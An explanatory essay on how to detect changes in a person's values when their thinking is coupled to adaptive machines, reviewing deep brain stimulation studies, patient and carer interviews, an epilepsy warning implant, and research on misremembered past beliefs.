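# Detecting Value Drift in People Whose Thinking Is Coupled to Adaptive Machines

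## Brain stimulators, AI systems and what it means for values to drift

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons implant electrodes in a chosen region of the brain, and a battery-powered generator sends electric pulses through them. Doctors use it mostly for Parkinson's disease, a progressive disorder that slows and stiffens movement. Some patients have also changed in mood, impulsiveness or sense of self. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025) note in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the psychological literature, that caregivers often see impulsivity and altered self-esteem after the operation more clearly than the patients do.

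A person's values may change while a machine is adapting to that person, who may be the last to notice. This practical problem is best documented in people with brain implants, but it does not depend on having one. Someone who talks every day with an AI assistant that stores what they said and adapts its answers also interacts over a long period with a machine that changes in response to them. Nobody has yet validated a way to monitor such a person for changes in what they value. The clinical record of deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a reasonable place to look for one, provided it is clear what the devices do and what would count as a change in values.

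### How deep brain stimulation works

The generator usually sits under the skin below the collarbone. US regulators approved the treatment for essential tremor in 1997, for Parkinson's disease in 2002 and, under a humanitarian exemption, for dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions) in 2003. Sremic and colleagues report that obsessive-compulsive disorder is the only psychiatric condition with US approval, also under an exemption. Research on depression and Tourette syndrome continues. In *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026) estimate that surgeons have placed at least 300,000 devices. Researchers still disagree about how the pulses help, though in most accounts they restore function in a disrupted brain circuit.

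Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease usually targets the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that is involved in movement and in holding back hasty choices. After surgery, a clinician programs the device by testing the several contacts on each implanted lead one at a time. *Deep Brain Stimulation Programming for Movement Disorders* (Koeglsperger, Palleis and colleagues, 2019) describes the common procedure. The clinician holds the pulse width at 60 microseconds and the frequency at 130 pulses per second, then raises the amplitude in steps of 0.1 to 0.5 milliamps (mA), noting where symptoms improve and where side effects begin. The gap between those two points is the therapeutic window. For daily use, the clinician chooses the contact that improves symptoms at the lowest current and has the widest window.

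Amplitude has the largest effect on motor symptoms. In one study that Koeglsperger and colleagues review, wrist rigidity improved at 0.7 to 1.7 mA and side effects appeared at 1.3 to 3.4 mA. The ranges overlap, so a current that helps one patient can cause side effects in another.

A treatment for stiffness can alter mood because the subthalamic nucleus has not only a motor territory but also an associative one, involved in thinking, and a limbic one, involved in emotion. Surgeons place leads to within about 1 to 2 millimetres of the target, and the brain can shift by 2 to 4 millimetres during the operation. Current that spreads into the limbic or associative territory may cause emotional or cognitive side effects, and the clinician can often respond by changing the contact or lowering the amplitude.

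People often describe DBS as reversible, and some of its effects do reverse quickly. Rigidity disappears within 20 seconds of switching on effective stimulation and returns within a minute of switching it off, though problems with posture and gait can take hours or days to respond. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, distinguishes two senses of the word. A change is reversible in one sense if it is temporary, like a cold, and in a fuller sense if someone can control when it ends. Effects that depend on ongoing stimulation are reversible in the fuller sense, at least in the short term. The operation as a whole is not, because inserting a lead can scar tissue, and some benefits have outlasted the stimulation in patients treated for more than four and a half years, possibly because their brains had reorganised. Switching the device off can therefore help show whether DBS caused a change, but a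 change that persists could still have come from the treatment.

### One turn of an adaptive loop

Constant DBS delivers the same pulses day and night until somebody changes the settings, while adaptive DBS adjusts the settings automatically, using signals the implant records from the brain.

Suppose a man's dose of levodopa, the standard Parkinson's drug, is wearing off and his movements are slowing. The implanted lead picks up the combined electrical activity of nearby nerve cells. The generator calculates the strength of that activity in the beta band, 13 to 30 cycles per second, because beta activity in the subthalamic nucleus tends to rise with slowness and rigidity. Call the result *b*. His clinicians have set a lower threshold *L* and an upper threshold *U* for *b*, along with a minimum and a maximum amplitude. The rule is short:

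- if *b* stays above *U*, raise the amplitude towards the maximum;
- if *b* stays below *L*, lower it towards the minimum;
- if *b* lies between them, leave the amplitude alone.

As the amplitude rises, stimulation suppresses the beta activity, so the next reading is lower. When the man's next pill takes effect, beta activity falls further and the stimulator reduces the current.

Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, programmed eight patients this way in Berlin. They first set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each patient's own daytime beta power. Among patients who stayed on adaptive DBS with the same contact as before, the amplitude limits averaged 1.71 and 2.28 mA, compared with the constant 2.04 mA they had received before. The device could therefore vary the current by about half a milliamp. Even so,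 patients needed nearly eight programming visits on average before the team found a satisfactory setting or gave up.

The reading *b* is only a proxy for the symptoms. Busch and colleagues found that walking could raise it through electrical artefacts of movement. Dyskinesia, the involuntary movement that too much treatment can cause, may also raise it, and the device then increases the current and can make the dyskinesia worse. A patient named Benjamin described the opposite error in Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026). For several weeks his device often failed to detect a strong enough beta signal and dropped the current to its minimum. He moved more slowly, slurred his speech and had a few falls. Adaptive mode did not let him make small adjustments himself, so he went back to constant stimulation. His is a single case, but in the Berlin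 group, stimulation had stuck at one of its limits in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres by the first follow-up visit.

Benjamin could tell that something was wrong because falls are hard to miss, but an error in a system that acted on mood might be much harder to notice. For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all working on adaptive trials. One imagined a device for obsessive-compulsive disorder that mistakes a patient's happiness at a family wedding for hypomania, an abnormally raised mood, and responds by bringing the symptoms back. Others worried that patients would not know an inappropriate adjustment had been made.

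### Where adaptive stimulation stands in 2026

Adaptive DBS has recently become an ordinary commercial product. Fleeting and colleagues date its clinical use to January 2025, and Medtronic (2025) announced US approval of its system for Parkinson's disease that February. In July 2026, the Milan company Newronika (2026) announced European certification of the latest version of its system. That system is still in a pivotal trial in the United States, according to G-MedTech's *Newronika Receives CE Mark for αDBS Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation System*.

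It is less clear whether adaptive DBS works better than constant DBS. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody has established clear superiority, and recommends constant stimulation as the default for patients without a reliable brain signal. The largest home-based trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who already had DBS. Adaptive stimulation gave them on average about 1.4 more hours a day of good symptom control without troublesome dyskinesia, but results varied widely between patients. With the two-threshold rule, 22 patients did better than on constant stimulation and 13 did worse. Patients also knew which type of stimulation they were receiving, which may have influenced what they recorded in their diaries.

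About 45% of the patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed fewer good hours on it. They may have been responding to something the diaries did not record, such as steadier days or a greater feeling of control, or their expectations may have influenced them. These explanations cannot be separated using the trial data, and the same ambiguity will arise whenever a person's own judgment disagrees with an outside measure.

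Koeglsperger and colleagues found only limited and inconsistent links between beta activity and mood or cognition, so the stimulators on sale cannot use beta activity to track either. In a laboratory experiment described by Fleeting and colleagues, Valerie Voon's team stimulated the subthalamic nucleus for one second whenever theta activity, a slower rhythm, crossed a threshold during a card game. Nine patients took fewer risks with this stimulation than without it. A system that the patients did not control had therefore altered their decisions about risk, but the experiment does not establish whether it also altered what they valued.

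### Three degrees of coupling

Coupling is a lasting link in which a person and a machine keep adjusting to each other. It has at least three degrees, which differ in how directly the machine acts on the brain.

A stimulator acts directly on brain tissue. Constant deep brain stimulation (DBS) barely counts as coupling, since the device changes only when somebody reprograms it, but adaptive DBS clearly counts.

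An advisory implant would read brain signals and alert its user to, for example, a possible oncoming seizure, and the user would decide what to do. One researcher whom Muñoz and colleagues interviewed suggested a step in this direction, a stimulator that alerts the patient before turning itself down so that the patient can override it. This would let the patient exercise judgement again, although a patient who always accepts the advice may be in much the same position as one who receives none.

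An AI assistant with memory has no contact with the brain. It keeps some record of what the user writes and uses it to shape later answers, while the user learns what to ask and how much to rely on the replies.

| | What the machine takes in | What it puts out | What the person can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulator | Brain signals if adaptive, nothing if constant | Electric pulses | Effects on body and mood, often not the adjustment |
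| Advisory implant | Brain signals | A warning or suggestion | The advice, but not how the signal led to it |
| AI assistant | Conversation and stored records of it | Conversation | Every answer, but rarely how the records shaped it |

The machines are not ordered by how much they change a person. A year of daily conversation with an AI system may change someone's values more than half a milliamp of stimulation in the motor territory.

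### Values and the things that look like them

A value is a lasting aim, such as loyalty or achievement, that a person uses to judge choices across many situations. Value priorities are the relative importance the person gives to their values, in general or during one decision. These working definitions are mainly meant to distinguish values from four other things that can produce the same behaviour.

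Mood is a passing state, lasting perhaps days or weeks, that affects how a person sees everything. A personality trait is a stable tendency in how someone feels and acts. Sremic and colleagues, following the standard psychiatric manual, describe personality as a persistent pattern of inner experience and behaviour. Someone's values can differ from what their traits suggest, since a shy person may value friendship above everything else. Ability is what a person can do, and opportunity is what their circumstances allow.

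Take an invented patient who stayed at home for years and begins to travel after DBS. She may value adventure more than she did. She may simply be able to walk again. A toy calculation shows why the travelling alone cannot decide between these. Suppose she scores each option by how well it serves adventure and family, weights the two scores by her priorities, and subtracts the physical effort:

score = (adventure weight × adventure) + (family weight × family) − effort

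Suppose a trip offers 9 points of adventure and 3 of family, while a weekend at home with her grandchildren offers 1 of adventure and 8 of family. Staying at home takes no effort.

| | Trip | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Before surgery: weights 0.5 and 0.5, trip effort 3 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| After, if only her walking changed: same weights, trip effort 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| After, if only her priorities changed: weights 0.8 and 0.2, trip effort 3 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

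She travels in both of the later cases, but her values have changed in only one. A better test would be a choice between two outings that demand the same effort, such as driving to a grandchild's football match or driving somewhere new. Better walking could not explain a switch from one to the other, but mood or opportunity still could. A few elated weeks might make every trip look more exciting, and a friend with a spare seat might add an option she never had. Real people do not choose by adding up points, but their choices can be ambiguous in the same way.

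### Value drift

The phrase "value drift" is common in writing about AI. On the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue intended goals, Dakara defines it as change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, often in ways nobody intended. For people, it can be defined more precisely as a gradual change in value priorities away from a recorded baseline.

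Under this definition, value drift can be good, bad or neutral. A new parent who cares less about promotion has drifted, and so has a gambler who has stopped caring about his family. Monitoring can at best establish that a person's priorities have changed and by how much. Deciding whether the change is welcome requires a separate judgement.

Drift also depends on the baseline. Sremic and colleagues report that some patients feel DBS has restored the self they had before the illness. Such a patient has changed since the week before surgery, but may be back to who they were ten years earlier.

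### Why begin with brain implants

Changes in a person are easier to study with DBS than with an AI assistant for three reasons. Stimulation starts on a known date, clinicians can raise, lower or stop the dose and observe the effect, and patients return repeatedly to a clinic that has reason to keep records. The devices now keep some records too, which let Busch and colleagues plot one patient's beta power and amplitude in ten-minute averages over 35 days. Use of an AI assistant often begins gradually and has no agreed unit of dose, and no one tracks most users over time.

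It is still hard to tell whether a stimulator caused a change in a patient, because Parkinson's disease continues to progress after the operation and doctors often reduce the patient's medication at about the same time. The comparison with AI is also limited because an assistant, unlike a stimulator, can offer reasons, which its user may weigh and rightly accept. A method that works for implants would have to be tested again on people whose minds changed through conversation.

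## What patients and families reported after brain implants

Until 2002, most reports of behavioural trouble after deep brain stimulation (DBS) were isolated case histories. That year Houeto and colleagues published a study of 24 people with Parkinson's disease whose operations had gone well by the usual standards. That study and later interviews by other teams are the best available guide to what a monitor for value drift would have to detect. However, few of the researchers asked about values, and much of what patients described was a change in something other than their values.

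### Better movement, troubled lives

The 24 patients had had stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus for 3 to 38 months. On average, their motor disability had fallen by 69.5% and their daily dose of levodopa and similar drugs by 60.5%. A psychologist interviewed each patient, with the spouse present, about work, leisure, family and marriage. Nine had adjusted well to life after surgery, and fifteen had moderate or severe difficulties.

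The team also asked a spouse or other relative to rate the patient on the Iowa scales of personality change. The relative scored characteristics such as initiative from 1 (excellent) to 7 (severely disturbed), once for the present and once for the six months before surgery. By these ratings, personality traits had improved in 35% of patients, worsened in 35% and stayed the same in 30%. The gains and losses cancelled out, so the group average showed no significant change even though 70% of patients were rated as changed. However, the relatives scored the earlier period from memory, up to three years later, and already knew the outcome.

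Two of the case histories show how hard such reports are to interpret. In one, a man of 61 moved much better after surgery but kept wanting more treatment. "I need more energy, more pep," he told the team. He raised his own levodopa dose and schemed to get his stimulation turned up, and his wife reported mood swings and gambling. His priorities seemed to have shifted. The team then discovered that he had concealed a period of alcohol misuse and an episode of hypomania, both from ten years before his Parkinson's began. They concluded that an old disorder had got worse.

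The other patient, aged 57, came off all his Parkinson's drugs after the operation. Four months later he no longer cared about seeing his friends. He was not sad, but he said he had lost his motivation, and added, "I miss the period when I was fighting." His interest came back after a month on bromocriptine, a drug that imitates dopamine, so he had probably kept his values and lost the drive to act on them, a state doctors call apathy.

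The sample may also have left out some of the worst outcomes. Of 28 consecutive patients, three refused to take part and one had died by suicide before the study began.

In a second study, published in 2006, Houeto's team used a standard personality questionnaire, the Temperament and Character Inventory. This time they found no change in traits or social adjustment, while depression, anxiety and quality of life improved. Reviewers disagree about the study's design. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation: In Search of Reliable Instruments*, call it retrospective. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, class it as prospective, which would make it the stronger of the two studies. The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the instruments differed and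 the inventory results were group averages.

Two other papers from 2006 looked at how patients fitted back into their lives. Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, assessed 29 patients before surgery and again 18 to 24 months later, using open-ended interviews as well as the usual scales. Movement improved markedly, but the researchers asked in their subtitle whether the result was "a distressed mind in a repaired body". Agid and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson's disease*, examined patients' personal, family and professional difficulties two years after the operation. Patients often moved well but found it hard to resume a normal life.

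Such difficulties alone are weak evidence that a patient's values have changed. A marriage can run into trouble because the patient wants different things, or because the spouse has spent ten years as a carer and no longer has that role.

### Estrangement in Parkinson's disease

Later researchers asked patients directly whether they still felt like themselves. For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease for about 45 minutes each, one to six years after surgery. Eight described some degree of self-estrangement, the feeling of no longer being quite oneself, which came and went for most of them.

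The most severe case was a woman who developed mania after the operation and attempted suicide. Her children told her they did not recognise her because she was so impulsive and kept changing her mind. "I can't be the real me anymore," she said, and she wished she could pull the implant out. She also described a new feeling of power. Nine days after surgery she walked 10 kilometres to an appointment, stopping on the way to buy a backless dress that was nothing like her usual clothes.

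More of the patients described what Gilbert and colleagues call restorative estrangement. They felt that their health or strength had returned, sometimes to a level they had never known before. One woman felt fifteen years younger, tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc in her back and spent two months in a wheelchair. Another set off on foot to reach her husband, who was several days' walk away. She knew at the time that she was not herself and that her stimulation had gone up that day, "so I knew it was fixable". She noticed the change, which was sudden and had a known date and an obvious possible cause. A gradual change in what someone cares about might have none of these features.

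Gilbert and colleagues also looked at which patients became estranged. None of the four who had lived fairly comfortably with their illness reported estrangement. Of the thirteen who had felt that the disease intruded on their lives, eight reported it and five gave answers too unclear to classify. The researchers concluded that people who feel more alienated by their illness beforehand feel more estranged afterwards. That is plausible, but the sample is tiny. If estrangement were unrelated to earlier feelings, all eight estranged patients would still fall in the group of thirteen about one time in nineteen. The patients were also describing their earlier feelings in hindsight.

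### Becoming "more myself" in obsessive-compulsive disorder

A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) has intrusive thoughts, or feels driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking, often for most of the day. Treatment is meant to change how the patient thinks and feels, so a psychological change is not necessarily a side effect.

De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 people in Amsterdam who had received DBS for OCD between six months and seven and a half years earlier. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed as a person, and one felt less herself. The question was ambiguous, because patients who said they had become a completely different person and patients who said they had not changed at all could both mean that they were now who they had always been underneath the compulsions.

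After brain stimulation for OCD, a patient the researchers call Adrian estimated that he had lost about 95% of his compulsions. He had changed within minutes of the first stimulation, though he did not realise it until somebody asked him. He became open and spontaneous, and his taste in music moved from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. Adrian had developed OCD at 13 and believed he was now the man he would have become without it. His wife said, "This is not the man I married." He talked to strangers in shops and failed to notice when people were annoyed with him. Other stimulation settings brought the compulsions straight back, so the couple had to choose between the compulsions and the strain on their marriage. Both could be right about how he had changed, because his baseline was an imagined life without OCD and hers was the person she had lived with.

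Patients had several ways of deciding whether a change was their own. Nine compared themselves with how they were before the illness, which was difficult if the illness had started in childhood. Some asked whether family or friends recognised them. Adrian noticed that he had started doing things his father used to do. One woman judged by whether she felt good about the new behaviour, although others disliked changes they still regarded as their own.

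De Haan and colleagues argue that most of their patients changed how they acted but kept the same values, convictions and outlook. For example, patients now dared to voice opinions they had always held and answered back to insults they had always hated. The conclusion about values is the most relevant one for a monitor, but the researchers based it on what patients told them and did not measure values separately. Their reports are still the most direct evidence in these studies, and they suggest that conduct can change greatly while values stay mostly the same.

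Janet, another of the Amsterdam patients, may be an exception. Before treatment, she was the person who listened and stepped in to help. Afterwards, she was much less interested in the people around her and would wait to see whether someone else would help. She said that "the preservation of the friendship" had once mattered more to her than how she felt about a friend's behaviour. Now she spoke her mind, even if that left her with no friends. She did not much like this, but on the whole she thought it was who she really was and that the OCD had made her adapt too much to others.

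### Patients and carers interviewed before and after

Most of these interviews took place only after surgery, but one study also included interviews beforehand. For *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*, Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2020) interviewed eleven Parkinson's patients in the Melbourne region and, separately, a carer for each, usually a spouse, in the weeks before the operation. They followed up with nine of the pairs about nine months after surgery.

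Before surgery, the researchers asked patients what they would not give up in exchange for better movement. Their answers included being caring, reliable and trustworthy. One said, "I have so many friends around me because I'm a caring person." Many participants did not know that DBS might affect personality, and several assumed that a doctor could fix any change by adjusting the stimulator.

The changes at follow-up went in several directions, and one patient could report more than one:

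| Change reported at follow-up | Patients (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Happier, more light-hearted or euphoric | 4 |
| Angry, frustrated or irritable | 5 |
| More depressed | 2 |
| Clearer and quicker thinking | 2 |
| Slower, more confused or forgetful | 3 |
| More impulsive or impatient | 3 |
| More assertive | 2 |
| Fixated or obsessive | 2 |
| Withdrawn | 3 |
| Demanding, disinhibited or insensitive | 1 |

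Participants thought the stimulation had affected the patient's personality in only three cases, and the social consequences were brief or minor. In one case, a man talked without stopping, rang people to say he would collect them in ten minutes, and did whatever came into his head, which frightened his wife. She was relieved when the neurologist changed the settings and the behaviour stopped, but she said her husband found this terrible because he had felt great. He did not mention the episode in his own interview.

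Another patient described committee work in both interviews. Before surgery, the patient chaired a committee by letting everyone else decide, and enjoyed seeing them produce a good result. Nine months after surgery, the patient was pressing the other members to get on with it and voting yes when everyone else voted no. The patient was a little embarrassed about this and described it as partly carelessness and partly being "self-focused". Hindsight could not have produced this contrast, because the first account was already on record.

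Several patients who responded well to treatment felt that their "old self" had returned. They had more energy and confidence, and went back to concerts and dinner parties. Carers often agreed, including the one whose words became the paper's title. Among patients with poorer results, slurred speech and bad balance damaged confidence more than any change in personality did. Participants generally worried more about falls than about changes in their character.

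The same group then interviewed six patients in a clinical trial of DBS for severe depression, along with five of their carers (Thomson, Segrave and colleagues, 2023, *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*). They held interviews before surgery and again 9 to 11 months after stimulation began, though one patient did not return for the second. Two patients with a lasting improvement in mood felt restored to an earlier self, while others noticed only glimpses of it. Three patients became irritable or angry in new ways, and one had manic episodes in which she acted out of character.

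Before the operation, one man in this trial asked what would happen if he came out of it as someone else: "I don't have the same values... How are we going to cope with that?" Afterwards he said he was definitely back to being the man he had been twenty years earlier. His wife agreed that he was more like the husband she remembered, though "just a little bit more self-centred", which she put down to his long illness. He may well have been right, but nobody had recorded what he valued before the operation or twenty years before it, so he could judge only by how he felt.

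### An implant that only gave warnings

A trial of an implant for people with epilepsy is useful because its device, unlike those discussed so far, delivered no current to the brain. Surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of the brain to record its activity, and a unit implanted below the collarbone sent the recordings out wirelessly. Software that had learned each patient's patterns estimated the likelihood of a seizure, and a handheld device signaled it with lights and sounds. The patient could then take medication or get somewhere safe.

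Fifteen people in Australia received the implant. For *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of them, five in person and one by email. Four said it had given them confidence or control. One man felt able to push on and do what he wanted, including playing cricket. Patient 4 took little notice of the warnings and "just kept on doing my own thing".

Patient 3 had had seizures since she was sixteen and coped by pretending that the epilepsy did not exist. The device made this impossible because it was "always beeping and always red". She had previously felt strange only during a seizure, but now she felt sick and different from other people all the time, and felt she had no control over what she was going to do. She became depressed, and recognised the feeling from earlier episodes.

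Patient 6 had always hated her epilepsy, which had brought her depression and years of teasing. The device felt alien to her at first, but she came to keep it beside her at night like a teddy bear. She slept better, was less stressed, and could bake and take a bath safely. "It was me, it became me," she said of the device, and with it "I found myself". She also said that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues take as a possible sign that she overestimated what she could do, as some of the Parkinson's patients had.

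The two women had the same kind of implant, and it affected them only through the information it gave them. They seem to have responded differently partly because the warnings contradicted how Patient 3 saw herself but relieved Patient 6 of a fear that had limited her life. The researchers suggest preparing patients for such effects and, until more is known, perhaps not offering the implant to people who already struggle with how their illness fits their self-image. These are the closest cases in the clinical record to using an AI assistant, which also affects its user only through information. Patient 3 described distress, and Patient 6 described confidence, relief and a strong attachment to the implant, but neither account shows a change in values.

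### Which reports are evidence of changed values

The reports describe five kinds of change, which often occur together in one person. A change counts as a change in values only if it lasts and shows in what the person prioritizes.

| Kind of change | Example | Evidence that values changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered mood | A "high" after surgery, irritability, depression | No. Mood can alter choices while priorities stay the same |
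| Hastier choice | Buying a dress on impulse, sudden plans to collect friends | Weak. The person may want the same things but stop to think less |
| Changed relationships and goals | Janet no longer putting friendship first | Sometimes, if one aim has lastingly given way to another |
| Estrangement | "I can't be the real me anymore" | No. It is a feeling about a change and does not identify what changed |
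| Restoration of an earlier self | Returning to concerts, feeling "back" after depression | Usually not. The person may again be able to act on values they always had |

Janet is the strongest candidate for value drift. She named two things she cared about, keeping a friend and acting on her own feelings, and said that their order had reversed. She also gave examples from more than one part of her life. But her old helpfulness may have come from anxiety, in which case the treatment removed a fear and left her to act on priorities she already had. An observer could begin to tell whether her values or only her anxiety had changed by asking about cases where anxiety played no part, such as whether she would once have been glad to help a friend when nobody would have blamed her for refusing.

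The committee chair, who used to enjoy other people's agreement and now overrides it, may care less about harmony or may only have become quicker to speak. The patient called it carelessness, which suggests the second explanation.

Estrangement is the easiest of the five to misread. The Parkinson's patient who set off to walk to her husband felt that she was not herself, but she presumably already loved him. Janet, whose priorities may have shifted, thought that on balance she had become more like herself. A monitor based only on the question "Do you still feel like yourself?" would have flagged the first woman and might have missed the second.

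### The dispute over how common the changes are

In a 2018 paper, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen set out to deflate what they called the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble. They argued that ethicists had built a large debate about threats to identity on thin evidence. Gilbert and other colleagues had already found that most philosophical discussions of the subject did not rest on first-hand studies, and that many assumed the operation had caused whatever followed it. According to Thomson and colleagues, critics also worry that alarming accounts may frighten people away from a treatment that would help them.

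The evidence gives the critics some support. Wilt and colleagues reviewed research on personality after DBS for Parkinson's disease and found very little evidence that traits such as extraversion or novelty-seeking change. Most studies found no change or mixed results. Psychiatric complications are better documented but are also common without an implant. In one trial cited by Ineichen and colleagues, 16.7% of patients with DBS had psychiatric adverse events, compared with 12.7% of those on the best available drug treatment. *A Mixed-methods Study of Deep Brain Stimulation's Temporal Impact* (Spagnolo and Spitale, 2025) compared three groups of six Swiss patients, who had lived with the device for one to two, three to six and seven to ten years. Satisfaction was similar in all three groups, which the researchers find reassuring about harm to the person. This is limited evidence, because the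 study did not follow the same people over time and a person whose values had drifted might still be satisfied.

Researchers may also have missed some changes. Most of the studies Wilt and colleagues reviewed were small and could have detected only large effects. Ineichen and colleagues argue that standard tests may miss subtle changes in convictions and values, and that such changes are probably under-reported. In one study they describe, 22% of patients and 44% of carers reported a change in personality that the standard scales did not properly register. Ineichen also co-wrote the 2018 critique. The two arguments are compatible, because thin evidence cannot show whether personality changes are common or rare.

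The two sides are also partly counting different things. Wilt and colleagues divide personality into three layers: broad traits, more specific motives that include goals and values, and the story people tell about their own lives. Nearly all the reassuring findings concern traits. Only a handful of studies cover goals and values, and most of them asked whether patients could pursue their goals more easily, which they generally could. One also asked how important patients considered their goals in work, leisure and social life, and the results were mixed. So the critics are probably right that DBS does not commonly turn people into someone else, but there are too few studies of goals and values to know how often it changes people's priorities.

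### What interviews can and cannot establish

Open interviews are a good way to find out what kinds of change exist. No standard questionnaire has an item for a man who feels he has met his natural self and likes Johnny Cash, or for one who misses the period when he was fighting his disease. Interviews can also show what a change means to the person, and interviewers can ask two people separately about the same event.

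These interview studies are a poor way to establish how often something happens. Even if the 17 patients whom Gilbert and colleagues interviewed had been a random sample, which they were not, eight cases of estrangement would be compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 70%. De Haan and colleagues deliberately chose patients with varied experiences, and therapists sometimes recommended patients for being articulate. That is a sensible way to discover the range of experiences, but it makes their count of 13 out of 18 nearly meaningless as a rate.

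An interview alone cannot show that the implant caused a change, and memory is an unreliable guide to what a patient was like before. Gilbert and colleagues recommend interviewing patients before the operation and at least twice afterwards, partly to see how far people deceive themselves about what they used to be like.

What people report also depends on wording. Most of the researchers left "personality" undefined so that patients could use their own ideas of it, and some people contradicted themselves within a few sentences. One carer in Melbourne first said that DBS had not changed her husband's personality. She then tried to describe how he had started to stand up for himself, rejected several words for it, and ended by saying that you might call it a slight personality change.

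## Why the person may not notice, and what relatives can add

A person whose values have drifted may sincerely deny it, for at least three reasons. They may not notice the change. They may know what they care about now but misremember what they cared about before, so the two seem to match. Or they may know they have changed and see nothing to report because they like the result. An outside observer could help someone who cannot see the change, and a written record could help someone who misremembers, but neither will make a person complain about a change they welcome.

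### Failing to perceive a change

Loss of insight is a familiar problem in neurology. People with degenerative brain diseases tend to rate themselves as less impaired than their caregivers do. Some researchers trace this to faults in the circuits that link the frontal lobes with deep brain structures, including the subthalamic nucleus. In a 2007 experiment by Frank and colleagues, DBS interfered with patients' normal tendency to slow down for difficult decisions. Stimulation might therefore make patients hastier and less able to notice their haste. Experiments support the hastiness, but the loss of self-monitoring is mostly extrapolated from research on people without implants.

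Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, looked for both effects in 40 Oslo patients, before surgery and after three months of subthalamic stimulation. Partway through the study they added a questionnaire on impulsiveness, which 20 patients and 17 close relatives completed both times. One scale measures lack of premeditation, which means not thinking about consequences before acting. The relatives' average rating of the patients rose from 20.8 to 24.5. If nothing had changed, a rise that large would occur less than 3% of the time. The patients' average rating of themselves rose from 22.2 to 23.5, which was not statistically significant.

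The researchers concluded that relatives seemed more sensitive to the change than patients. But the patients' scores moved in the same direction, and patient and relative ratings did not differ significantly on any scale. Pham and colleagues report an average change of 3.1 points for relatives (slightly less than the difference between the two averages) and 1.3 for patients. If the two groups were independent, the 1.8-point gap would be about 1.1 times its standard error, and it would need to be about twice to be significant.

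The relatives' result is also weak evidence on its own. The team made 17 before-and-after comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and had no comparison group of similar patients who didn't have surgery. They found three significant changes, when chance alone would produce about one. The other two changes were in the patients' own answers, which described them as less persistent and lower in "self-transcendence", which covers spirituality and self-forgetfulness. So these patients did notice some changes in themselves. Impaired insight remains plausible, but nobody checked the relatives' ratings against the patients' behaviour, and the relatives may have overestimated the change.

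### Misremembering the starting point

Even someone with perfect insight into their present values can only compare them with the past values they remember. In 1989 the psychologist Ross proposed that people don't retrieve their old attitudes but reconstruct them, starting from what they think now and adjusting for how much they assume they have changed. On this account, someone who assumes their views are stable will remember always having held their current ones. The theory also allows for the opposite error, in which a patient who expects surgery to alter their personality remembers their old self as more different than it was.

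In a 1973 experiment, Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on bussing pupils to achieve racial integration. They then put the students in small groups that agreed on the issue, each with a confederate of the researchers who argued strongly for the other side. The students shifted towards the confederate's position, and afterwards they remembered their original opinions as closer to their new ones than they had been.

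Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, tested how well students remembered their earlier belief in a factual claim, that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Psychology students rated the claim from 1 to 9 at the start of a semester, and the researchers invited those with firm views on either side to take part. Some weeks later, these students read a text that argued for only one side. They then wrote down their current belief, handed in the sheet, and tried to recall their original rating. In the averages below, a low number means a firm view on the student's original side.

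| | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, text opposed their view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, text supported their view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, text opposed their view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, text supported their view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students whose text opposed their view moved by 1.79 points on average but remembered moving by only 0.44, about a quarter of the real change. The proportion was the same in the second experiment. Some of the error is probably an artefact, because the researchers had picked students with extreme answers, and such a group's later answers tend to be more moderate. But students' recalled answers differed from their original ones by only about 0.4 points when the text agreed with them, compared with about 1.3 when it opposed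 them. Students who remembered the text better were no more accurate about their old beliefs.

Few of these students had children, so they probably had little stake in the question. Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023), in *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased*, studied opinions that mattered more to the people who held them. In late 2022, they asked 1,644 German adults to recall answers they had given about the pandemic in 2020 or early 2021. People's memories depended strongly on their current views. Vaccinated people recalled rating their chance of infection at 4.30 on a seven-point scale, but had actually rated it at 3.68. The overestimate was larger among those who identified strongly with being vaccinated. Unvaccinated people who identified strongly with being unvaccinated tended to remember a lower risk.

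The team then tried to correct the bias. In an experiment with 3,105 people, neither a warning about it nor a lottery ticket for accurate answers significantly improved recall. In another, with 906 people, the chance of a 25-euro bonus reduced the bias but did not remove it, so part of the error seems to come from a lack of motivation to remember accurately. The failed warning is more important for a monitor, because it means that telling people they tend to misremember their old values is unlikely to substitute for having recorded them.

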